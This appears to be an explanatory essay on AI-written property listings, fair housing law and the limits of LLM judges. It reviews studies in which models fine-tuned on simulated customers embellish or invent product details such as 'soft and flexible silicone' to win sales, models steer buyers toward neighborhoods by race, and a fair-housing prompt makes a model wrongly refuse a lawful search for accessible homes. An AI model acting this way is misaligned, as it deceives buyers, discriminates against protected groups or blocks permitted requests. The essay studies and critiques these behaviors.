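About 100 potential buyers from Illinois who were familiar with the Chicago market each compared ten pairs of home descriptions. For each pair, they saw photographs and basic facts about the home and chose a description without knowing who or what had written either one. Buyers preferred the full system's descriptions to those by professional agents 70% of the time. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, the full system scored 1318, GPT-4o with only the home's attributes scored 1052, and the agents scored 947. Under the paper's formula, the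 gap between the system and the agents implies a win rate of about 89%, so the direct figure of 70% is safer to use.

Better grammar alone doesn't explain the result. In a separate test against agents' descriptions that GPT-4o had polished, AI Realtor won 254 comparisons, lost 51 and tied 31.

AI Realtor's descriptions gained appeal without losing accuracy, at least on the facts the researchers checked. GPT-4o compared each description with the recorded price, floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms, and human annotators repeated the comparison. AI Realtor was more accurate than the agents on these figures and about as accurate on a looser check of the address and the home's recorded selling points. Some of the agents' errors were only generous rounding, such as "nearly 2,000" square feet for a home of 1,828.

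Wu and colleagues asked buyers which description they preferred and checked the descriptions for factual accuracy, but they did not measure fair housing compliance. A wrong bedroom count would lower a description's accuracy score, but the phrase "perfect for a young couple" normally would not, because the fact-checks had no entry for who should live in the home. The writing prompts asked for persuasive, concise copy and did not mention housing law. The 70% win rate therefore does not show how many descriptions a landlord or seller could lawfully publish.

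One winning description, for a condo in Lincoln Park, advertised "a safe, walkable community" and mentioned safety again at the end. The paper lists only some of its data columns, but none of those records crime, so the claim may have had no factual basis. "Safe" is probably lawful here, and HUD's April 2026 letter on crime and school information makes a federal complaint about it less likely.

The rater's comment does not support the conclusion that the promise of safety won the comparison. The rater complained about missing facts and mentioned neither safety nor the people who live in Lincoln Park: "Description B doesnt even have the size, location, or other important facts." As printed, Description B is the winning text, but Wu and colleagues treat the remark as a complaint about the losing description, which an agent wrote. Their reading makes more sense because the losing description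 names only the neighborhood, while the winner gives a street address.

### Why tailoring leads to describing the buyer

The facts about a flat are fixed, so a writer who needs different copy for each buyer has two main options. One is to change which facts to emphasize. For a parent with a toddler, the Chicago listing could open with the second bedroom and the washer and dryer. The other is to describe the buyer, with a phrase such as "ideal for a young family". The writer soon runs out of relevant facts but can always describe the buyer, which immediately makes the copy feel personal. However, fair housing law restricts these descriptions when they refer to a protected class.

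In one example, AI Realtor described a three-bedroom condo in Bronzeville, another Chicago neighborhood, as "perfectly situated for a single mother seeking convenience and safety". The system wrote copy for one participant at a time, so it presumably took this detail from her answers. In a public advertisement, the phrase would be hard to defend. It describes the preferred buyer by sex and by having children, which federal law protects, and by marital status, which Illinois also protects.

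The case is less clear when only one buyer sees the text, because a single mother might see the phrase as attentive service. But section 804(c) covers statements as well as advertisements, and a system that writes this way for everyone will describe the same home differently to different groups. HUD warned about that practice in its 2024 guidance, which has since been withdrawn.

The Bronzeville description lost to plain GPT-4o's version, which the rater said got to the point faster. The rater did not object to "single mother", so this comparison is no evidence that the phrase helped or hurt.

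Plain GPT-4o also described buyers. Its winning description of a five-bedroom house in Bridgeport called it "perfect for families seeking both comfort and style". That wording is less risky than "perfect for a young couple", because familial status protections cover only people who have children.

AI Realtor used a more troubling phrase when it described a $110,000 condo in Hyde Park as ideal for "those prioritizing safety and cultural alignment". "Cultural alignment" most likely refers to the other residents. Wu and colleagues present this listing beside one for a $1,875,000 house in Bucktown to show that the system adapts its tone to the price. The cheaper home's description stresses security and reassurance, while the expensive one's stresses light, glass and views. Two hand-picked examples can't show whether the system promises safety mainly in cheaper areas.

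Tailoring can also affect which homes a buyer hears about. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, tested this for the National Fair Housing Alliance by asking seven language models to recommend zip codes in Chicago, Houston, New York and Los Angeles. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or did not mention race. Some gave no preferences, some gave one of four sets, and some also invited the model to infer the buyer's priorities. Two sets included subjective qualities such as safety, walkability and community.

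With no preferences in the prompt, in every combination of city and race at least one model favored areas where more residents shared the buyer's race. Adding preferences usually increased the number of models that steered buyers, though the pattern varied. The models consistently sent White buyers toward majority-White areas, but the direction for Hispanic buyers changed between conditions. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and the study tested recommendations, not the wording of advertisements. The results still raise a concern about personalized copy, because a model may interpret the same request for safety differently depending on the buyer's race.

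### Training a model on simulated customers

AI Realtor's developers did not train it on buyers' choices, so their results can't show how such training affects a model's honesty. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested that effect in product sales, election campaigns and social media posts. The title refers to gaining competitive success by giving up good behavior.

In the sales task, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, with instructions to encourage purchases "while staying true to the provided description". For each of 1,024 training products, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the customers, using short biographies.

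El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trained on the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning it wrote before that pitch. In text feedback, it trained on the same material and also learned to predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

The researchers then tested the models on another 1,024 products. Simulated customers compared each trained model's pitches with those of its untrained version, and GPT-4o flagged pitches that might involve unfair or deceptive practices.

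| Model and training method | Win rate against untrained version | Pitches flagged before | Pitches flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |

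The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced Llama's gain of 6.26 points, with a 5.7% rise in flagged pitches. Text feedback produced the 14.0% rise, with a gain of 5.93 points. Both gains are percentage points above an even split between two pitches, not increases in sales.

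The 14% rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%, amounts to only about three more flagged pitches among 1,024. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. The untrained Llama had 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches, and the version trained with text feedback had 28, 26 and 26, so the whole difference comes from one run. If the trained model simply copied the mix of winning pitches, a misleading claim would only have to add about a quarter of a standard deviation to a pitch's score to produce this rise.

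El and Zou found stronger evidence in a second experiment, which repeated the training with basic demographic details such as age, education and income in place of the biographies. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and all three checks of the trained model flagged more pitches than any check of the untrained one. Across both kinds of customer, the average rate rose in all eight sales comparisons. This makes a real increase in misleading claims likely, although its size is uncertain.

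The link with appeal is less clear. Qwen had the largest relative increase in the table, but its win rate barely improved, so greater appeal can't be the whole explanation. In the social media task, posts by the trained versions of Llama got more likes and contained fewer invented figures.

Pitches for a Garmin watch case show how a misleading claim can enter the copy. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included a claim of "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described "soft and flexible silicone", a material that wasn't in the product description. A specific material helps a shopper picture the case, and a simulated customer can't inspect the case to check the claim.

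The measurement is rough. GPT-4o judged whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as judging whether the pitch misdescribed the product. Its answers matched human labels on 18 of 20 pitches in a check, with no false alarms among the ten harmless ones. But ten pitches are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 2% or 3%, and even a rate that low could account for most of the flagged pitches.

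El and Zou also tested whether the gain in appeal carried over to people. Participants compared pitches that Llama wrote for 49 products before and after training with text feedback, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests. This comparison did not test whether misleading pitches won more often than honest ones.

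A model can also match people's preferences in aggregate while often mispredicting individual choices. When Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to predict which property description a particular buyer would choose, it was right only 61.6% of the time. One cause of the errors they could explain was the model's tendency to favor longer text.

The experiment suggests that training a small model to win over customers can make it somewhat more likely to embellish, even when its instructions tell it to stick to the facts. It did not test for discriminatory wording. A sales pitch for a watch case has little reason to mention a protected class, and GPT-4o was not asked to look for such mentions. Developers of larger models may also restrict some kinds of training. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o-mini on the election task but allowed the sales task.

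### The missing count of violations

No one appears to have published a count of fair housing violations in AI-written listings in 2025 or 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) warned that AI-written property descriptions could contribute to racial steering, but its study tested ways to tell AI text from human text and did not measure how often AI listings broke the law.

The alliance's researchers came closer in a 2025 poster, *Assessing Sources of Bias*. Samad, Lam and colleagues took 800 listings from the same four cities, chosen to cover areas with Black, Hispanic and White majorities as well as integrated areas. Seven models wrote descriptions from prompts that added the zip code, the surroundings and finally a racial identity. The researchers also tested whether hiding the zip code reduced bias.

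They measured how positive, long and readable the descriptions were. The tone was highly positive and changed little between prompts, but mentioning race increased what the poster calls language-related hallucinations, even when the zip code was hidden.

The steady tone is weak evidence of fair treatment, because a measure of sentiment would score "perfect for a young couple" much like "perfect for summer evenings on the balcony". The researchers still planned to analyze the meaning of the descriptions. The National Fair Housing Alliance describes the results as preliminary, and its research lab lists no later study of property descriptions.

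A direct test of the mechanism would need legal labels on all the drafts, including those that lost. Fair housing lawyers could label each draft without knowing its score, and researchers could then compare the violation rate among all drafts with the rate among winners. Wu and colleagues plan to release their evaluation data, which could allow a first version of this test. Lawyers could label the descriptions that buyers compared and check whether those with legally doubtful phrases won more often than similar descriptions without them.

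## Why a general judge misses a violation

Current models know a good deal of law, so ignorance of the law doesn't readily explain why an AI judge would prefer listing B. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 861 law exam questions, 603 of them from the United States. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 88 points out of 100, and human reviewers who marked a sample of its answers gave it 85.

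A model with that much legal knowledge can still choose the listing with the phrase "adult building". It may do so for any of five reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

| Why the judge passes the text | Housing example | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked about the law | The prompt asks which listing is more helpful and creative | Instruction |
| Other qualities outweigh the legal answer | The judge objects to "adult building" but likes the morning light more | Method of scoring |
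| The deciding fact is not in the text | "No vouchers", in a listing that names no city | Information |
| The judge has the wrong rule or misapplies it | It treats vouchers as unprotected in Chicago | Knowledge, or skill in using it |
| The violation is a difference between texts | Black and white buyers hear about different neighborhoods | Method of comparison |

### Nobody asked about the law

If a landlord's writing tool uses a judge to pick the more helpful, relevant and creative listing, B may be the correct choice by those criteria. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues uses roughly the same ones.

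The tests developers use to choose a judge have the same gap. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three common benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answers people preferred, RewardBench consists of chosen and rejected answers, and JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong in subjects such as mathematics and coding. None of them tests whether a text is lawful to publish.

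Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, is far better than GPT-4o, released in 2024, at finding errors but only slightly better at predicting human preferences. It matched the correct label on 96% of JudgeBench items, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it agreed with people 85% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. On a test like MT-Bench, a judge that rejected listing B for legal reasons would lose a point if the human raters had liked B.

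A high score on a general criterion such as accuracy is not a reliable sign that copy is lawful. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews attempts to grade legal writing automatically. In one, the scores of a judge that assessed general correctness correlated with legal experts' scores at only 0.02 to 0.08. In another, open models graded German criminal law papers without a sample solution or marking scheme, and their grades were almost unrelated to the human ones. A judge that used ten general criteria and a reference solution did much better, reaching 0.76.

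A capable judge may still flag an obvious violation without being asked. No one appears to have measured how often this happens with housing advertisements, so for now the safest assumption is that a judge checks only what its prompt specifies. That limit is easy to remove by adding the rule to the prompt, though the next section shows that this does not solve every problem.

### The legal answer counts for too little

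Suppose the developer does ask about legality. The judge scores both listings from 1 to 10 on four criteria and correctly gives B a low mark for legality. The scores are invented.

| | Vividness | Clarity | Completeness | Legality | Equal weights | Vividness counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing A | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 7.75 | 6.83 |
| Listing B | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.25 | 7.83 |

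A wins if the judge's overall verdict weights every criterion equally, but B wins if vividness counts three times as much as any other criterion, even though the judge found the violation.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that judges of that period weighted criteria in ways they had not been instructed to. The researchers changed the Arena-Hard instructions so that the judge gave a preference on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as overall. They then compared the scores of a group of models, mostly versions of a small Llama 3 model that had been further trained in different ways.

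Across four judges, style had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could do little to distinguish between them.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the answers of the top-scoring model. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

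The second experiment is stronger evidence because the first has other possible explanations. The models may have been about equally safe on those questions. A judge may also choose the better answer overall and then score style to match. The correlations compare whole models, so they do not show how a judge would trade style against safety in a single pair of texts. "Safety" here meant harmlessness, and legality was not among the five criteria.

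Attractive writing can also raise the legality score itself through the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality influences the scores for others. A judge that rates B's morning-light imagery highly might then give it a 6 for legality where a careful reader would give it a 3. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in 12 judges that scored two sets of student essays. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. No judge showed a stronger effect than the more susceptible human rater.

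Newer judges mostly no longer favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, at least under the one prompt they used. Some judges still favored an answer for its position. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, departing from an even split by 19 percentage points, so the order of the two listings could sometimes decide the result.

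Fluent writing still misleads some recent judges. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones, but an automated judge reversed the order. It gave human drafts an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. On the usual Elo formula, that gap means GPT-5.2's drafts would beat the human ones practically every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes judges that similarly reward fluent text despite factual errors and mistake clear organization for completeness.

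None of these studies included a legal criterion, so nobody yet knows how often a current judge recognizes that a listing is unlawful and prefers it anyway. When that happens, teaching the judge more law will not help, because the scoring method lets a listing's appeal offset its violation.

### The deciding fact is not in the text

Listing B does not name Chicago, so a judge that receives only the listing's text can't determine whether "No vouchers" is lawful, even if it can accurately state the law of every American city. A developer can give the judge the address, which many listing tools will already have.

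Other facts are harder to get. Even a fair housing lawyer who saw only the advertisement would have to ask the landlord whether an "adult building" qualifies for the older persons exemption.

Suppose 100 listings use the same sentence about an adult building, but only 30 of the buildings qualify for the exemption. (These figures are invented.) A judge that passes the sentence misses 70 violations, and one that flags it raises 30 false alarms. Reading the sentence more carefully can't reduce both errors. Other words in the listing sometimes help. For example, B addresses a young couple, so the building is probably not housing for older people.

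A judge that lacks a fact should ask for it, but in a standard comparison it must name a winner or declare a tie. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) allowed the judges they tested to answer "cannot assess." A checker with that option could flag a missing fact, but it would still have to use the option. Han and colleagues found that models writing legal analyses sometimes added evidence or expert opinions that the case record did not contain. Those models were writing answers, not judging them, but a judge could similarly fill a gap by assuming that an adult building must be a retirement community.

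### The judge has the wrong rule or misapplies it

A model learns law from text written at different times, so changes in fair housing law can lead it to miss violations or flag lawful copy. A judge that relies on material from before 2023 may miss Illinois's statewide protection for voucher holders. One that learned from the industry's older warnings about steering may flag a neutral reference to crime statistics, even though HUD has defended such references since April 2026.

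These errors are plausible, but no published test appears to show how often preference judges apply outdated housing law. A developer can reduce the risk by putting the current rule in the prompt, but only for rules someone has thought to look up.

Applying the rule is harder, as *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) found. The study entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. For the written part, each model drafted a judgment from a set of facts, with access to legal provisions and past rulings. The official examining committee marked the judgments. GPT-4o, given the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, then marked them too.

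| Author of the judgment | Legal substance, committee (of 90) | Legal substance, GPT-4o (of 90) | Language, committee (of 10) | Language, GPT-4o (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

All three models failed with the committee but would have passed comfortably with GPT-4o. The committee and GPT-4o gave two of the models similar marks for language, but they disagreed sharply about the law on all three. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every model 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every model 28. Karp and colleagues put the models' substantive accuracy below 40%.

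The drafts also looked more competent than they were. A non-expert could mistake GPT-4.1's drafts for a professional's work, and one committee member remarked that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The committee had a favorable first impression before it found invented provisions and irrelevant case law.

GPT-4o had the criteria, the facts and the correct analysis, but still credited legal arguments that experts rejected. That failure is informative, though three texts and one judge from 2024 are a small basis for any general claim. The equivalent in housing would be a judge that can quote section 804(c) but accepts "adult building" because the rest of the listing sounds professional.

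Later comparisons with specialists give mixed results. Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score exam answers against a reference answer, and its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those of human reviewers. When it scored arguments about real Chinese court cases against a three-part rubric, the correlation with two practicing lawyers was only 0.31. Part of the gap is noise, because the lawyers scored answers to just ten prompts and agreed with each other only moderately. Still, GPT-5.5 was good at checking answers against a known solution and much less reliable at assessing arguments on questions with more than one reasonable answer.

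*AppellateGen* (2026) reports a better result. Four legal experts reviewed 50 generated appeal judgments, and the LLM judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.45 for factual consistency and up to 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), however, a practicing lawyer rated GPT-4.1 mini clearly better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the LLM judge detected no significant difference. These studies cover different legal systems and tasks, and none concerns advertising. They give a developer no grounds to assume that an LLM judge will agree with a fair housing lawyer, and good reason to check.

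Nagl's review suggests, as a rule of thumb, that LLM judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. A current model can probably tell whether "perfect for a young couple" is a violation. It may not be able to tell whether the listing's reference to St. Odile's Church is one, because lawyers could disagree about it. In a Thai bar exam study that Nagl describes, three examiners disagreed on a point the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 scored at or near the majority view and none reproduced the defensible minority one. A judge may therefore present a disputed phrase as settled.

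Asking several models helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth, with ρ as the average correlation, is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these ten judges it gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the researchers' figure.

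Rao and Callison-Burch found a more extreme pattern among judges with identical criteria. In the cases where one inexpensive judging model was most confident and wrong, three LLM judges had given the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors. The tasks did not involve law, but if several judges make the same mistake about adult buildings, a unanimous vote for listing B is weak evidence that it is lawful. The risk may be greatest when one family of models both writes and judges the copy, since, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* points out, the judge may be unable to recognize the kinds of error its own family makes.

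### The violation is a difference between texts

Suppose two families with the same budget ask an assistant where to look for an apartment in Chicago, and both want good schools and parks. The family that says it is Black gets five zip codes on the South Side, while the family that says it is white gets five on the North Side. Each answer is polite and relevant, and neither contains a forbidden word, so a judge that reads only one of them finds nothing wrong. Pairwise comparison doesn't help, because a preference judge compares two answers to the same person.

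Samad and colleagues found this pattern in their 2026 audit. They ran every combination of city, buyer and prompt 20 times, which produced 2,880 results for each of seven models, or 20,160 in all. Each result was a list of five zip codes. They then calculated whether a model recommended an area more often as the share of residents of a given race rose.

When the request described a family in Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended majority-Black areas on the South Side to Black buyers. Those areas often scored low on an index of income, poverty, employment and similar measures. For Hispanic buyers, white buyers and buyers of unstated race with the same preferences, the models mostly recommended areas on the North Side, which generally scored higher.

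Such preferences usually led more models to steer, but in Houston they reversed the tendency to send Black buyers toward majority-Black areas. A test in one city with one kind of request could therefore miss steering that appears in other cities or with other requests.

Samad and colleagues built on an earlier audit, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), in which Liu, So and colleagues sent 168,000 prompts to GPT-4 about renting and buying homes in ten large US cities. They varied the homeseeker's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. GPT-4 tended to direct Black and white people to areas where their own race was the majority, especially in more segregated cities, and often directed voucher holders to areas with fewer opportunities. Its recommendations for people who did not mention their race were closest to those for white people.

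Both audits tested models that are now old, and Samad and colleagues ask others to repeat their work on newer ones.

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested newer models on a narrower task. It gave two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 a fixed list of 120 real New York listings and asked for the best five for an invented renter. Each request had a neutral version, two versions with names as identity cues, and one that disclosed a housing voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. In the exception, Claude chose slightly cheaper flats for voucher holders. Another 105 comparisons, of the recommended neighborhoods, also showed no significant difference.

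Lo's result is encouraging but does not show that newer models have stopped steering. The models chose from a list, whereas models in the earlier audits could name any area in the city. Lo also notes that the study could reliably detect only rent differences of about $350 a month or more. Repeating a question to the same model changed the results more than changing the identity cue did, so a difference between two individual answers is weak evidence of steering.

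Catching steering requires a different method, in which someone sends many matched requests and compares the answers, much as fair housing groups send paired testers to the same landlord. These studies contain no evidence that a judge needs more legal knowledge to catch steering.

### Whether untrained people would do better

Guidelines for human annotators may also lack a legal question, as those from Wang and colleagues do. No published study appears to have tested how often ordinary annotators notice a fair housing violation, so there is no evidence that untrained people would catch more violations than an LLM judge.

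People without legal training can judge legal answers consistently if they have the solution. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors, without specialized legal expertise, marked a model's answers as correct or incorrect using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM judge agreed with the human verdict on 88% of the answers and was stricter in nearly all the rest.

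Legal training helps, but legally trained readers still disagree with each other and are still influenced by presentation. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a marking guide. A single professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the group's average. Other research in the review found that law essays tend to get higher grades when they are longer, use more legal jargon or have more legible handwriting.

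Lawyers did much better when they compared texts directly. In *JudgmentBench*, another study in the review, practicing attorneys compared answers to legal tasks that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys' pairwise choices closely matched the intended order, with a correlation of 0.91. GPT-5.4's pairwise choices had a correlation of only 0.38 with the attorneys' rankings. A preference judge with the right training can evidently tell good legal work from bad, at least when the quality differs as much as it did here.

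Housing advertisements are unusual because their legality depends partly on how an ordinary reader would understand them. A rater without legal training can say whether "quiet adult building" suggests that children are unwelcome, and her answer may be more useful than her opinion on which listing is better. One rater can't stand in for the ordinary reader, but an AI developer could ask several, including some with children. The raters would still need help with the rest of the law, since few would know which buildings may exclude children or that Chicago protects voucher holders. They might also object to lawful phrases such as "master bedroom".

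## What happens when the judge is given the rule

Adding fair housing law to a judge's instructions removes the simplest cause of missed violations, which is that the judge wasn't asked to check for them. But the judge may then also flag lawful references to protected classes. The closest published evidence on both effects comes from the property website Zillow, whose engineers and lawyers built several checks in 2024. Those checks covered searches and chatbot answers, not advertisements, and used models that are now old.

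### Three checks on the same searches

Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024) describes a planned assistant that would talk to home seekers much as an agent does. The company wanted to catch messages that could lead the assistant into steering or another violation. It gave three example searches. The first asked for neighborhoods with a particular ethnic makeup and used the word "Indian". The second asked for apartments that do not accept housing assistance, and the third asked for homes with features for people with disabilities. Zillow wanted a check to flag the first two but pass the third, on the assumption that the person needed such a home.

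The simplest check was an instruction in the assistant's prompt to obey fair housing laws and politely refuse any query that referred to a protected class. The instruction listed nine of these classes. The model refused all three searches.

The model's refusal to search for accessible homes was a false alarm caused by the prompt. The Fair Housing Act forbids preferences based on disability, but Zillow's prompt forbade any mention of disability. The model also refused the search about housing assistance, although the prompt did not list source of income as a protected class.

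Zillow also considered a stop list, a set of forbidden terms that a program searches for. The program gives the same answer every time, which a language model may not, but it ignores context. With "Indian" on the list, it would catch the search about ethnicity but also block searches for homes in Indian Wells, California, or near the National Museum of the American Indian in Washington. "Disabilities" is also ambiguous, since one person may use the word to ask for a ramp and another to avoid disabled neighbors. Zillow concluded that a stop list should contain only the worst terms. A stop list in a landlord's writing tool would have similar trouble with "adult", which appears in both "adult building" and "two blocks from the adult education center".

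The remaining check was a compliance classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. Zillow fine-tuned it on examples labeled compliant or non-compliant. This is similar to fitting a reward model, except that each example has its own correct label instead of being compared with another example. The classifier can therefore assess a single text, and the developer can choose how high the estimated risk must be before the program flags it.

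| Search | Desired result | Prompt instruction | Stop list with only "do not accept Section 8" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhoods by ethnic makeup | Flag | Flag | Pass (missed) | Flag |
| Apartments that refuse housing assistance | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Accessible homes | Pass | Flag (false alarm) | Pass | Pass |

Only the classifier gave the desired answer on all three searches, but three examples chosen to explain a problem can't show how often a check errs. Zillow recommended using all three methods together. In its design, the stop list and classifier check both the user's message and the assistant's draft reply, and the user sees a preset message if the reply is flagged. The company later released the classifier as open-source software. Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI* describes steering as the main target and leaves developers to decide what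 their systems should do after a flag.

### Where the labels came from

Zillow made its own labeled fair housing dataset because none existed at the time. It collected real estate searches and customers' questions, most of which were compliant. To get more violations, staff inserted protected characteristics and discriminatory phrases into compliant queries, and legal and housing experts wrote other examples by hand. Zillow then gave a sample of the queries to a language model and collected its replies.

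People labeled each sentence in the replies to non-compliant queries, following guidelines from legal experts. A language model proposed labels for the rest of the material, and human experts reviewed them. Zillow then created more examples by paraphrasing, translating text into another language and back, and swapping neighboring characters.

The company labeled individual sentences because often only one sentence in a long reply was non-compliant. If the whole reply is labeled "non-compliant", the classifier has difficulty learning which sentence broke the rules.

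In listing B, even a sentence is too large a unit to label. One sentence invites the reader to "unwind in a quiet adult building in a safe neighborhood, steps from St. Odile's Church". It contains an unlawful phrase, a harmless adjective and two disputed phrases. "Non-compliant" would be the correct label for the sentence, but a classifier trained on many such labels might learn to flag any mention of a church.

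Zillow measured how much its labeled replies helped using recall, the share of violations that a check flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The invented check in the first section has a recall of 60% (12 of 20) and a precision of 67% (12 of 18). Adding the replies to Zillow's training data improved precision most when recall was about 60%. At that level, a classifier misses 40% of violations, and Zillow considered high recall the more important goal.

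Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *FairHome*, published a Zillow dataset of about 75,000 examples across nine protected categories, each with a yes-or-no label for compliance risk. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.91, ahead of GPT-4 and several other general models. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 0.91 could mean that precision and recall were both 91%. It could also mean perfect precision with 83.5% recall, where about one violation in six was missed, or perfect recall with 83.5% precision, where about one flag in six was a false alarm. A landlord would want to know which of these applied, and the score alone doesn't show it. The comparison also favored the classifier, because it had trained on labels from the same process as the test labels.

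A yes-or-no label doesn't record where a property is. Zillow's list of protected characteristics combined federal, state and local law, and the company treated a search for apartments that refuse housing assistance as non-compliant regardless of location. That is a sensible precaution for a national website, but a check trained on this policy would probably flag "No vouchers" even in places where it is legal.

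### Scores with and without a reference answer

In *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot*, Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues (2024) used queries from the same dataset to train a chatbot based on the small open model Llama 3 8B. They then used LLM judges to compare it with other models.

In one test, GPT-4 scored chatbots' answers to queries that might provoke a violation. Its instructions named the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, and told it to penalize steering and biased language even when the facts seemed correct. With these instructions alone, GPT-4 gave every chatbot an average score of at least 88 out of 100. When it scored the answers against a reference answer for each query, the averages ranged from 49 to 85.

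| Chatbot | Safety score without a reference | Safety score with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.91 | 74.99 |
| GPT-4 | 99.57 | 65.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.62 | 66.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.30 | 59.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.25 | 67.43 |
| Llama 3 8B, shown five examples | 98.04 | 49.47 |
| Zillow's chatbot | 99.41 | 84.64 |

GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, following a prompt that assumed every query was non-compliant. It had to refuse hateful queries. For the others, it had to explain the legal problem, give a general answer that avoided it, and refer the user to a specialist if necessary. For this test, the judge was also instructed that an answer should acknowledge the non-compliance. A chatbot that gave a lawful answer without the explanation would therefore lose points, so the lower scores don't mean that GPT-4 had been overlooking violations. Zillow's chatbot had been trained on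 answers like the reference answers, which helps explain its lead.

The reference answers describe how Zillow wanted a chatbot to behave, and the law does not require all of that behavior. A buyer doesn't violate the Fair Housing Act by asking a question. Madani and colleagues call a query "non-compliant" if it could lead a chatbot into a violation. One such query asked for towns with a "pro-life supporting community", although political opinion is not a federal protected class.

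Giving the small Llama model five examples raised its score without a reference from 88 to 98 but lowered its score with a reference from 67 to 49. If both scores measured compliance with housing law, they should have moved in the same direction.

### Why the comparisons looked better

A second test compared how safely two chatbots answered. Zillow's legal team wrote 60 conversations, containing 124 queries, that might lead a chatbot to break housing or lending law. GPT-4o compared the answers in light of the two federal acts, with instructions to ignore helpfulness. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

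Four annotators, two of them legal experts, ranked the answers of Zillow's chatbot and three rivals. The judge and the annotators agreed 95.56% of the time when neither called a tie, and 64% of the time when ties were included. The annotators were fairly consistent with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

This result is compatible with the bunched scores in the first test. A judge can recognize the safer of two answers even if it would give both of them 95, though the safer answer may still be unlawful.

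Many of the comparisons were also easy. Across the three match-ups that the annotators ranked, about 95% of GPT-4o's untied verdicts favored Zillow's chatbot. A program that always picked Zillow's chatbot would have matched those verdicts almost as well as the annotators did. If the annotators favored it just as consistently, high agreement between them and GPT-4o was nearly guaranteed.

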